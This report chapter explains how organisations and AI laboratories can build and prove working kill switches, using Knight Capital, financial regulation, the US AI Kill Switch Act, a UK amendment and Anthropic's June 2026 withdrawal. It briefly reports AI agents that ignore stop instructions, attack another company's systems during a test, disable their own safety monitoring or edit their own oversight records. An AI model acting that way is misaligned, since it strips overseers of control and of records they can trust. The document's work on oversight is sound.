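The stock trading industry has the longest experience of stopping fast automated decisions. Its best-known failure to do so was at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The SEC describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the code that detected when an order was complete. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function kept buying and selling after it had filled them.

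In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Every stage of a stop went badly:

- **Noticing.** From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. The market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. At the open, senior staff did see a large position building up, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
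- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it misbehaved. The SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- **Acting.** Staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old function too.

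The last mistake is a strong argument for stopping the system before diagnosing the fault. An engineer at our lender who saw server C disagree with servers A and B on 4 March could also have changed the wrong servers.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, which were the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### Who can order a stop

To stop a system, a person needs the authority to do so, a working login, and a way to find out that something is wrong. These are often split among three people. At a lender, for example, an engineer might get the alert, the head of credit might have the authority, and a contractor might have the password.

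Laws and guidelines differ on who can have a system stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares their halting provisions, includes a provision that lets a state agency require a developer to suspend or recall a system. Under NIST's voluntary guidance, organisations should assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, but no outside authority has the power to require a suspension or recall.

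The lender should let one person on duty halt the system without asking anyone, and require two people to restart it. An unnecessary halt creates an hour of manual work, and a manager who fears being blamed for that will hesitate. The lender could reduce that fear by writing down conditions that always justify a halt, such as a decline rate twice the usual level for ten minutes. Each shift also needs a deputy with a tested login.

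### A switch outside the system

The switch should work even when the system is failing. If the lender had tried to halt its servers on 4 March by sending out a new rule that passed every application to staff, server C wouldn't have received it until 14:20 because it was cut off.

The lender could solve this by making each server request permission to continue from a separate stop service, say every 30 seconds. A server that gets no reply stops making decisions. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, a technologist's account of building such controls, also recommends making them fail closed, so that a broken control halts the system. A fault in the stop service would then halt the whole loan system, but the lender can pass applications to staff, as it does when its log fails.

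An AI agent may also ignore or work around an instruction to stop. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. "Stop if an officer tells you to" is a reasonable line in a prompt, but the lender shouldn't count it as a stop switch. A switch at the mail gateway is better because it can block the agent's emails whatever the agent does.

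Suppliers now sell hardware for stopping AI agents. NVIDIA's Sentry monitors agents from a separate security zone, and the company says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. That figure covers only the last stage of a stop. It also doesn't apply to an agent that sends the wrong file to an approved valuer, because that agent hasn't left its boundary.

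### 420 credit limits

The loan system received about 84 applications a day in March, so a ten-minute delay in stopping it would rarely affect more than one or two people. Suppose the lender also uses AI to review existing customers' credit limits, at 40 decisions a minute. At 10:00 on 12 May 2026, after an update, the credit-limit system starts treating monthly incomes as annual ones and cuts limits it should have left alone.

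| Stage | Time | Length | Decisions made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 10:00:00 to 10:06:00 | 6 minutes | 240 |
| Deciding to halt | 10:06:00 to 10:10:00 | 4 minutes | 160 |
| Taking effect | 10:10:00 to 10:10:30 | 30 seconds | 20 |
| Total | | 10.5 minutes | 420 |

The lender has to re-examine all 420 decisions, including those that left a limit unchanged, because the same error could have hidden a good reason to raise it. An engineer who counted from the alert at 10:06 would find only 180 of them.

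The switch itself accounts for just 20 of the 420, although suppliers tend to advertise its speed. Faster noticing and deciding would help much more:

| Improvement | Total time | Decisions to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| The halt takes effect instantly | 10 minutes | 400 |
| The duty manager decides in 1 minute | 7.5 minutes | 300 |
| An alert reaches the duty manager after 1 minute | 5.5 minutes | 220 |
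| Both of the last two | 2.5 minutes | 100 |

An incomplete halt can cancel out these gains. If three servers share the work equally and one of them misses the command for ten minutes, it makes about 133 more decisions. The halt therefore lasts from the time someone pressed the button until the last server makes its last decision.

### What trading firms have to prove

The EU has required trading firms to have a kill switch since January 2018. The rule is Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, and the articles around it cover alerts, contacts and tests. A lender could adapt most of them:

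| Article | A trading firm must | The lender could |
|---|---|---|
| 2(2) | Keep compliance staff in contact with whoever can use the kill switch, or give them access to it | Give risk staff the duty manager's number and a deputy's |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each | Hold queued letters and payments by system and policy version |
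| 14 | Be able to shut down without disorderly trading, and test its continuity plan every year | Practise deciding applications by hand |
| 15(3) | Disable a strategy automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Pause limit reviews after 50 cuts in ten minutes |
| 16(4) | Periodically test how staff with enough authority reach each other in an emergency, including out of hours | Call the duty manager on a Sunday night |
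| 16(5) | Generate alerts within five seconds of the event | Set a time limit for its own alerts |

On 12 May the automatic pause would have been the most useful of these. If every decision were a cut, the system would have reached 50 cuts in 75 seconds, long before anyone noticed the fault. The pause could also stop the system when nothing was wrong, for example if many customers really did lose income in the same month.

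Article 12 covers only orders that the market hasn't yet executed. A kill switch would have prevented many of Knight's later trades, but Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of connecting a single button to every system, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. This is a good test for auditors to use too, and the lender fails it if halting its three servers takes three managers' approval.

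RTS 6 also requires an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it if the firm has such a unit, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm must test that its systems and controls, including the kill switch, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. The test must not affect live trading. RTS 6 requires more testing than the AI Act's provisions on stopping, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to use the switch on the live system.

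ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives non-binding guidance that a firm that outsources its algorithms should still be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent or help. ESMA also calls it good practice to consider retesting a kill switch after its logic changes. Earlier test results may not apply to the changed switch.

The United States relies more on automatic limits. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set limits and orders that look like duplicates. Financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review the controls at least once a year and document the review, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

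Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the loss. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not accept as equivalent. The reviews behind the certificate had bigger problems. Some staff thought they had to evaluate the controls, others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed, and nobody considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

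Supervisors still find similar weaknesses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that keep no record of which systems and controls they reviewed each year. Its examples of good practice include checking that automatic blocks trigger. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms under the UK version of RTS 6. Most understood their obligations well. However, some self-assessments skipped parts of the rules, and some inventories didn't name the people approved to operate each algorithm. Where external auditors reviewed a self-assessment, they often recommended improvements. A lender's yearly self-assessment would probably benefit from external review too.

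### Evidence from weak to strong

An auditor of the lender might receive any of these:

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Management meant someone to have the authority | That person may have left or have no login |
| Configuration screen | Someone set up a stop control | The button may not reach every server |
| Test in a copy of the system | The control works on similar software | The copy may have one server, no queue and no print firm |
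| Timed drill in live operation | Staff stopped the real system on that date | Staff may have expected the drill |
| Record of a real halt | Staff noticed an actual fault and stopped the system | The next fault may be harder to spot |

The first two are evidence of design. A test in a copy of the system helps find mistakes safely, and the lender should run one before every live drill, but it can't show that the night shift knows the phone number. The record of a real halt comes last because nobody could prepare for the halt.

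The order can change with the circumstances. A real halt in 2023, when the lender had one server, is weaker evidence than a drill on all three servers last month. A halt that went badly is still useful evidence. If it took an hour, the auditor knows the lender can stop the system in an hour. That may be acceptable for loans, but it would mean 2,400 wrong decisions in the limit review.

The auditor should check the lender's account of a halt against outside records. If the lender claims that everything stopped at 10:10:30, the payments system and the print firm should have received nothing from the lender after that time except work that staff released by hand.

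### Running a live drill

1. Write down what should stop, how quickly, and what counts as a pass. Choose a supervisor who can call off the drill.
2. Rehearse in a copy of the system, and make sure that enough staff are available to take over.
3. Insert fictional applications that produce an obvious fault, such as approvals far below the minimum score. Block any payment on them, as in the planted-error tests.
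4. Don't tell the people on duty when the drill will happen. Start the clock at the first faulty decision.
5. Let the duty manager halt the system with the normal login and switch. Nobody should help unless the supervisor ends the drill.
6. Send a test application to every server, try an old token at the mail gateway, and look for queued work and helper programs that are still running.
7. Have staff decide real applications by hand for at least half an hour.
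8. Remove the test data, have two people approve the restart, and watch the first decisions closely.

The lender should repeat the drill at least yearly and after any change to the switch, the servers or the supplier. Some drills should take place at night, and at least one should start with a server cut off from the network.

Step 8 is easy to neglect. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of test data to its recovery checklist, but did not examine whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred.

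The drill record should contain:

- the times of the first faulty decision, the alert, the order to halt, and the last decision on each server;
- who received the alert, who ordered the halt, and why;
- how many letters and payments the software held back, and how many had already gone out;
- which credentials the lender revoked, and any later attempts to use them;
- when staff took over, when the system restarted, and who approved that;
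- anything that failed, who will fix it, and the date of the next test.

The audit trail must keep running during the halt. If the lender stops the log along with the system, it loses the entries that prove the halt worked. Sending a checkpoint to the outside firm right after the halt would protect the record from later alteration.

Even if 12 out of 12 drills succeed, the lender can be 95% confident only that no more than about 22% of such halts would fail, by the same calculation as for the 60 clean overrides. With three out of three, the limit is about 63%. The lender can't realistically run hundreds of drills, so it should make each one test something different and investigate every near miss.

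### What ISACA's respondents know

ISACA's 2026 poll suggests that few organisations practise any of this. Only 12% of respondents reported a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems that their organisation tests regularly, according to ISACA. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
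| Don't know | 56% |
| Within 60 minutes | 32% |
| More than 60 minutes | 7% |

These figures measure what respondents believe, because ISACA did not time any halts. A privacy specialist who answered "don't know" may have a colleague who has run a shutdown drill, and someone who answered "within 60 minutes" may have in mind a stop control that nobody has tested. The percentages also cannot be read as shares of organisations, since a large employer could have several respondents.

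The poll is still informative, because people whose job is to check systems ought to know whether a tested stop exists. If more than half of them don't know how long a halt would take, some would probably lose time finding out during an incident. An auditor can run a small version of the poll at the lender by putting the same questions separately to an engineer, a duty manager and a risk officer: who can halt the system, on what grounds, and how fast? If their answers differ, the auditor has a useful warning before checking any logs.

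### When a stop does harm

A sudden stop can itself cause damage. If the lender's software halts after sending a payment but before recording it, a restart might pay the applicant twice. There may also be nobody left who can do the work by hand. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's point that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical.

The other complaint is that a stop comes too late to contain the incident. In an opinion article, *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Jane Smith (2026) rejects the kill switch in favour of containment, which limits in advance what a system can reach. Knight's experience partly supports this, because the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted stock after the orders stopped. A firm-wide limit that automatically blocked orders would have restricted the loss even if nobody had noticed the fault.

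But containment depends on someone foreseeing which actions to restrict. The lender's credit-limit system had permission to cut limits, and on 12 May it acted within that permission. Only a cap on the number of cuts or a person able to switch the system off would have ended the incident. The lender needs both, and can add milder measures between normal operation and a full stop. The Singapore Consensus recommends a similar progression: slowing an agent down, then pausing, isolating and finally terminating it. Hemingway's experiments add a spending ceiling and a control that breaks repetitive loops.

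| Measure | When it helps | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | The alert may be false | Wrong decisions continue at a lower rate |
| Require approval for each action | Only some actions look wrong | Officers may approve without reading when there are too many |
| Pause one function | The fault is clearly in that function | Someone may have blamed the wrong one |
| Isolate the system | It might spread the problem or leak data | Work already sent out continues |
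| Stop everything | Nobody understands the fault | The fallback has to work immediately |

An automatic slowdown can give a person more time to decide whether to stop the system. If the alert at 10:06 had immediately cut the limit review from 40 decisions a minute to 4, the last four and a half minutes would have added 18 decisions instead of 180. The total would have fallen from 420 to 258, and a false alarm would have done almost no harm. A slowdown would not help against an agent about to delete the customer database, because it can do that in a single action.

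A sequence of measures also gives people more to decide under pressure. The lender should set the threshold for each measure in advance and let the duty manager skip straight to a full stop. To make that stop safer, the software should finish or cancel each payment completely before halting, and give every payment a unique number so that a restart can't repeat it. People will stop the system sooner if they know they can undo the stop, and *Distributional AGI Safety* also calls for safe ways to resume when a stop proves unnecessary.

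A supplier or a government could also shut down the model that reads payslips, and the lender would then need the same fallback at a time it didn't choose. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such a shutdown could disrupt daily work and advises organisations to plan for it. The lender can already have officers type in incomes by hand, so the drill should include a day's worth of payslips.

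### Could anyone have stopped the loan system on 4 March?

With a recent drill, the lender could give the auditor this answer:

> The duty manager, Tom Reeve, and a deputy could each halt the loan system alone, and both were at work on the afternoon of 4 March 2026. In an unannounced live drill on 11 February, Reeve noticed a planted fault after 2 minutes 10 seconds and ordered a halt 3 minutes 30 seconds later. All three servers stopped within another 25 seconds, including server C, which we had cut off from the policy distribution server beforehand. The mail gateway rejected the agent's old token. Staff decided applications by hand for 40 minutes. One decline letter had already reached the print firm, which now holds letters for an hour so that we can recall them. We did not change the stop switch or the servers between the drill and 4 March. If the new minimum of 620 had been a typing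 error for 602, we could have found every decline with a score from 602 to 619 and decided those applications again.

The answer includes a failure, which makes it more believable, and the drill took place before the date in question. A drill in August would have shown little about March. If the lender had only a manual and a button, the auditor might report this finding:

The lender could not show that anyone was able to stop its loan system on 4 March 2026. Its policy gives this authority only to the head of credit, who was on leave that day and had no deputy. The administration screen has a stop button, but the lender had never used it on the live system. In a test the auditor observed on 14 September, the button stopped servers A and B within 20 seconds, but server C continued for nine minutes. The lender should name a duty manager and a deputy for every shift, and give each server a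 stop control that does not depend on the policy distribution server. It should also run a timed live drill at least once a year and after every change to the stop controls.

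## How could a developer of the most capable models prove that it can halt them?

A laboratory could prove that it can halt a model by stopping it in a timed drill while outsiders check, from records the laboratory doesn't control, that no copy is still running. The lender only had to stop three servers and an agent, but the laboratory that supplies its payslip model may run that model on thousands of servers, some owned by other companies. The closest public example so far is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, which tested only part of what a full halt requires.

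### Where the copies run

| Where copies run | Who can stop them | Evidence from outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's servers, for customers | The laboratory | Test requests that an assessor sends through ordinary customer accounts |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner, the laboratory or both, depending on the contract | The partner's log of the last request it answered |
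| The laboratory's servers, for staff and internal agents | The laboratory | An assessor's comparison of the server list with power and network records |
| The computers of people who downloaded the model | Each of those people | None |

The last row applies when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have, so it should claim only that it can halt the copies it controls. The same limit applies to stolen copies.

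A developer halting a model can easily overlook internal use, because no customer notices when it continues. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). At least one of the models was unreleased, so cutting off customer access would not have stopped it.

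Sampling servers is a poor way to check that a model has stopped. If an assessor picks 60 of a laboratory's 20,000 servers at random and finds the model running on none of them, nearly 1,000 servers could still be running it, by the same calculation as for the 60 clean overrides. An agent could continue its work on just one, so the assessor needs to check every server automatically, using a list that the laboratory's agents can't edit.

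In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Evidence of a halt therefore has to come from outside the system the laboratory is trying to stop, just as the lender needed independent records to find its missing decisions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would require some developers to keep the ability to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. Otherwise it lapses and someone must reintroduce it, though Lieu will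 by then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets two main tests. The computing power used to develop its AI system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer's cloud partner could also meet these tests, because the definition includes companies that operate a system incorporating the technology. Purely academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

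The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue and would fall outside the bill for at least its first months. If it applies to a company's models as a group, the duties would begin immediately and might extend to models the company hasn't released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle this, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

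DHS would also have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The difference between the first two matters to an auditor because a laboratory can end users' access by rejecting their requests while its own agents continue to use the model. Only the end of inference shows that the model has stopped running.

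DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as running the model more slowly, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. These are similar to the slowdown and pause the lender could use. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### An order and the audit after it

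The government could order a halt only after what the bill calls a covered incident. There are four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. An order would then work like this:

1. DHS consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action in proportion to the incident.
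2. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, and tells users about the order as far as practicable.
3. The company confirms to DHS that it has carried out the order.
4. DHS verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. DHS reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

Step 4 is the best part of the bill for an auditor because the government would not have to rely on the company's word. But the audit would come after an emergency, too late to prevent the damage from a failed stop control. The bill doesn't require routine drills. DHS could recommend them in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but the mandatory rules would be due three months earlier.

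A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company would face penalties of up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Technical defects are exempt if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for a company that finds a fault during its own drill and repairs it. But without required drills, a company that never tests its stop control may not discover a defect until DHS orders a halt, and could then try to claim the same exemption.

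The reporting deadline is also slow for an emergency power, since a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. As in the lender's credit-limit fault, most of the delay is likely to come before anyone uses the switch, and that delay could be much longer when the people deciding whether to use it are in another organisation.

### The incidents behind the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but neither event fits the bill's text easily.

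The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models got out of their controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside one. The wording doesn't settle this, but Congress could fix it by adding a sentence about models that escape a test.

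The bill would probably not have authorised the June order in the Anthropic case. It would let DHS order a halt only after a covered incident had occurred. The government was worried about a way to get around a model's safeguards, which is a reason to fear an incident but not an incident itself. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down, but it might have had to do the same under this bill.

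### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to ordinary users on 9 June 2026. It received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. It adds that Anthropic considered the safeguard problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

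Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday, according to Fortune (2026). If "late on Friday" means before midnight Eastern time, the withdrawal took less than 6 hours and 40 minutes from the arrival of the letter. That includes the time Anthropic took to read the letter, decide how to comply and act. There is no public breakdown of these stages, so disabling the models may itself have taken seconds or hours. The models came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026).

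As a real halt under pressure, this is good evidence that Anthropic can end customers' access on the same day and restore it later. It is weaker evidence about the other abilities in the bill:

| Ability | Evidence from June 2026 |
|---|---|
| End users' access | Strong, because customers lost both models within hours |
| Suspend particular users | Weak, because Anthropic could not apply the order to foreign nationals alone |
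| Stop inference | Unclear, because customers can't see whether internal work continued |
| Shut the system down | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Move users to an earlier version | Partial, because older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available |

eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not separate them by nationality in real time. An auditor should ask a laboratory which groups of users it can suspend separately. If the laboratory can't identify the group that an order names, it has to suspend everyone to comply.

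The government's concern in June was also about what people might do with the models. Nobody has suggested that the models resisted the withdrawal, so the episode shows little about how to halt a model that resists.

### The British amendment on data centres

British lawmakers proposed a power that would cover the buildings as well as the models. The Labour MP Alex Sobel first proposed it in the House of Commons, with eleven other MPs from several parties as sponsors, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. It appears as a new clause after Clause 29 in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August.

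Under the Lords version, regulations could let a government minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that many people or essential services use. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the US bill, this would not require ten deaths or a loss of control first.

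The British text also does more to test the switch. The regulations would have to require:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- a secure channel for receiving the order;
- regular emergency exercises;
- an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before operations resume.

Failure to comply would be an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The Commons version placed these duties only on data centre operators. The Lords version adds AI providers, which is sensible because a data centre operator may not know which model its tenants are running. The duties would apply to data centres that train AI as well as those that serve customers, so an exercise could include a model that no customer has used.

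The government rejected the idea in September. According to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), its opposition makes the amendment unlikely to become law. A week earlier, Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says the government's amendment would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Inspection powers could help someone check a stop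 control, but they would not let the government order a shutdown.

The underlying bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would pass it. The announcement also calls for an international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

### Arguments for and against a government switch

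Supporters of the US bill argue that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, wants Congress to act before a crisis. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects developers that have them to win more customers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which also worked on Sobel's amendment, supports the bill but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from much more capable AI.

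In Britain, Clement-Jones called the proposed power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damages critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The British government's main objection to a kill switch is that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The Cabinet Office said the UK therefore "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects a British switch to offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

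This is a strong objection to relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker objection to having one. The switch would not help against a model that runs abroad, but it could stop one that runs in a British data centre. The objection is also weaker against the US bill, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, warns that authorities considering whether to shut down a data centre may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure that many other services need. A shutdown order might also reach only part of the system, while the model and its backups are in another country. Mapping these dependencies beforehand and running the exercises in the amendment would help, because they would show which hospitals or banks would lose service.

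Researchers at the University of Surrey worry about the opposite problem, that a foreign government could switch off models a country depends on. After the June withdrawal, they recommended running advanced models locally and recording the possible loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms. But a model that runs on a customer's own computers, while harder for a foreign government to withdraw, may also be harder for its developer to halt in an emergency.

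### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors now work inside two leading laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

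| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR, and less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

This is a clear improvement on the written answers and interviews that METR mostly relied on in its 2025 review. An on-site assessor could watch a halt, choose its time and collect the cloud partners' logs directly. But neither arrangement, as announced, specifically commits the company to a shutdown test. Anthropic's assessors may have the access to observe one, while OpenAI's would also need the test to fall within their agreed scope.

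Redaction is a difficulty because details of a stop control could help an attacker or a model defeat it, so the company has good reason to keep the mechanism secret. It has much less reason to hide when the drill took place, how long each stage took or how many copies kept running, so a useful agreement would guarantee that assessors can publish those results.

The US government has added two deadlines to put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

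The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might use. Until those standards exist, each auditor and company will have to agree on what counts as a pass. As reported, companies don't specifically have to demonstrate a halt by either deadline. The January standards could add that requirement, and they would be more useful if they also set a time limit and required evidence about internal copies and cloud partners.

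### A halt that customers hardly notice

Stopping a popular model for a drill would disrupt millions of people, so a developer needs less disruptive ways to test a halt. It could measure how long a complete halt takes when it retires an old model, since it has to switch that model off anyway and customers have had notice. It could also halt a new model before release, when only staff depend on it, or halt a model in one region at a time. Retiring a model doesn't test whether anyone notices a fault, so some drills should begin with a fault planted in an internal model.

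With such a drill behind it, a fictional laboratory could answer the auditor like this:

> We timed a full halt when we retired an older model on 18 October 2026. It was running on 6,200 servers, of which 1,900 belonged to two cloud partners. The assessor chose the time, and our duty engineer ordered the halt at 02:10 UTC. Our customer servers stopped by 02:16 and both partners' servers by 02:31. Both partners sent their logs directly to the assessor. Power and network records showed that a research cluster missing from our list was still running 40 copies. We stopped them at 03:05 and added the cluster to the list. On 9 November we halted our newest internal model, and the assessor found no copies running after four minutes. Both models use the same stop controls. We have never published the weights of either model. We can't rule out a stolen copy, but we have found no sign of one.

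If the laboratory had tested only its public service, the auditor might report this finding:

The laboratory could not show that it can halt its most capable model. In a drill, it ended customers' access within 20 minutes but did not try to halt the copies that its staff and internal agents use. Its list of running copies comes from software that those agents can edit, and one cloud partner has never practised a halt. The laboratory should keep a list of copies outside the agents' control, include every partner and all internal use in a timed drill, and let an outside assessor publish the results.
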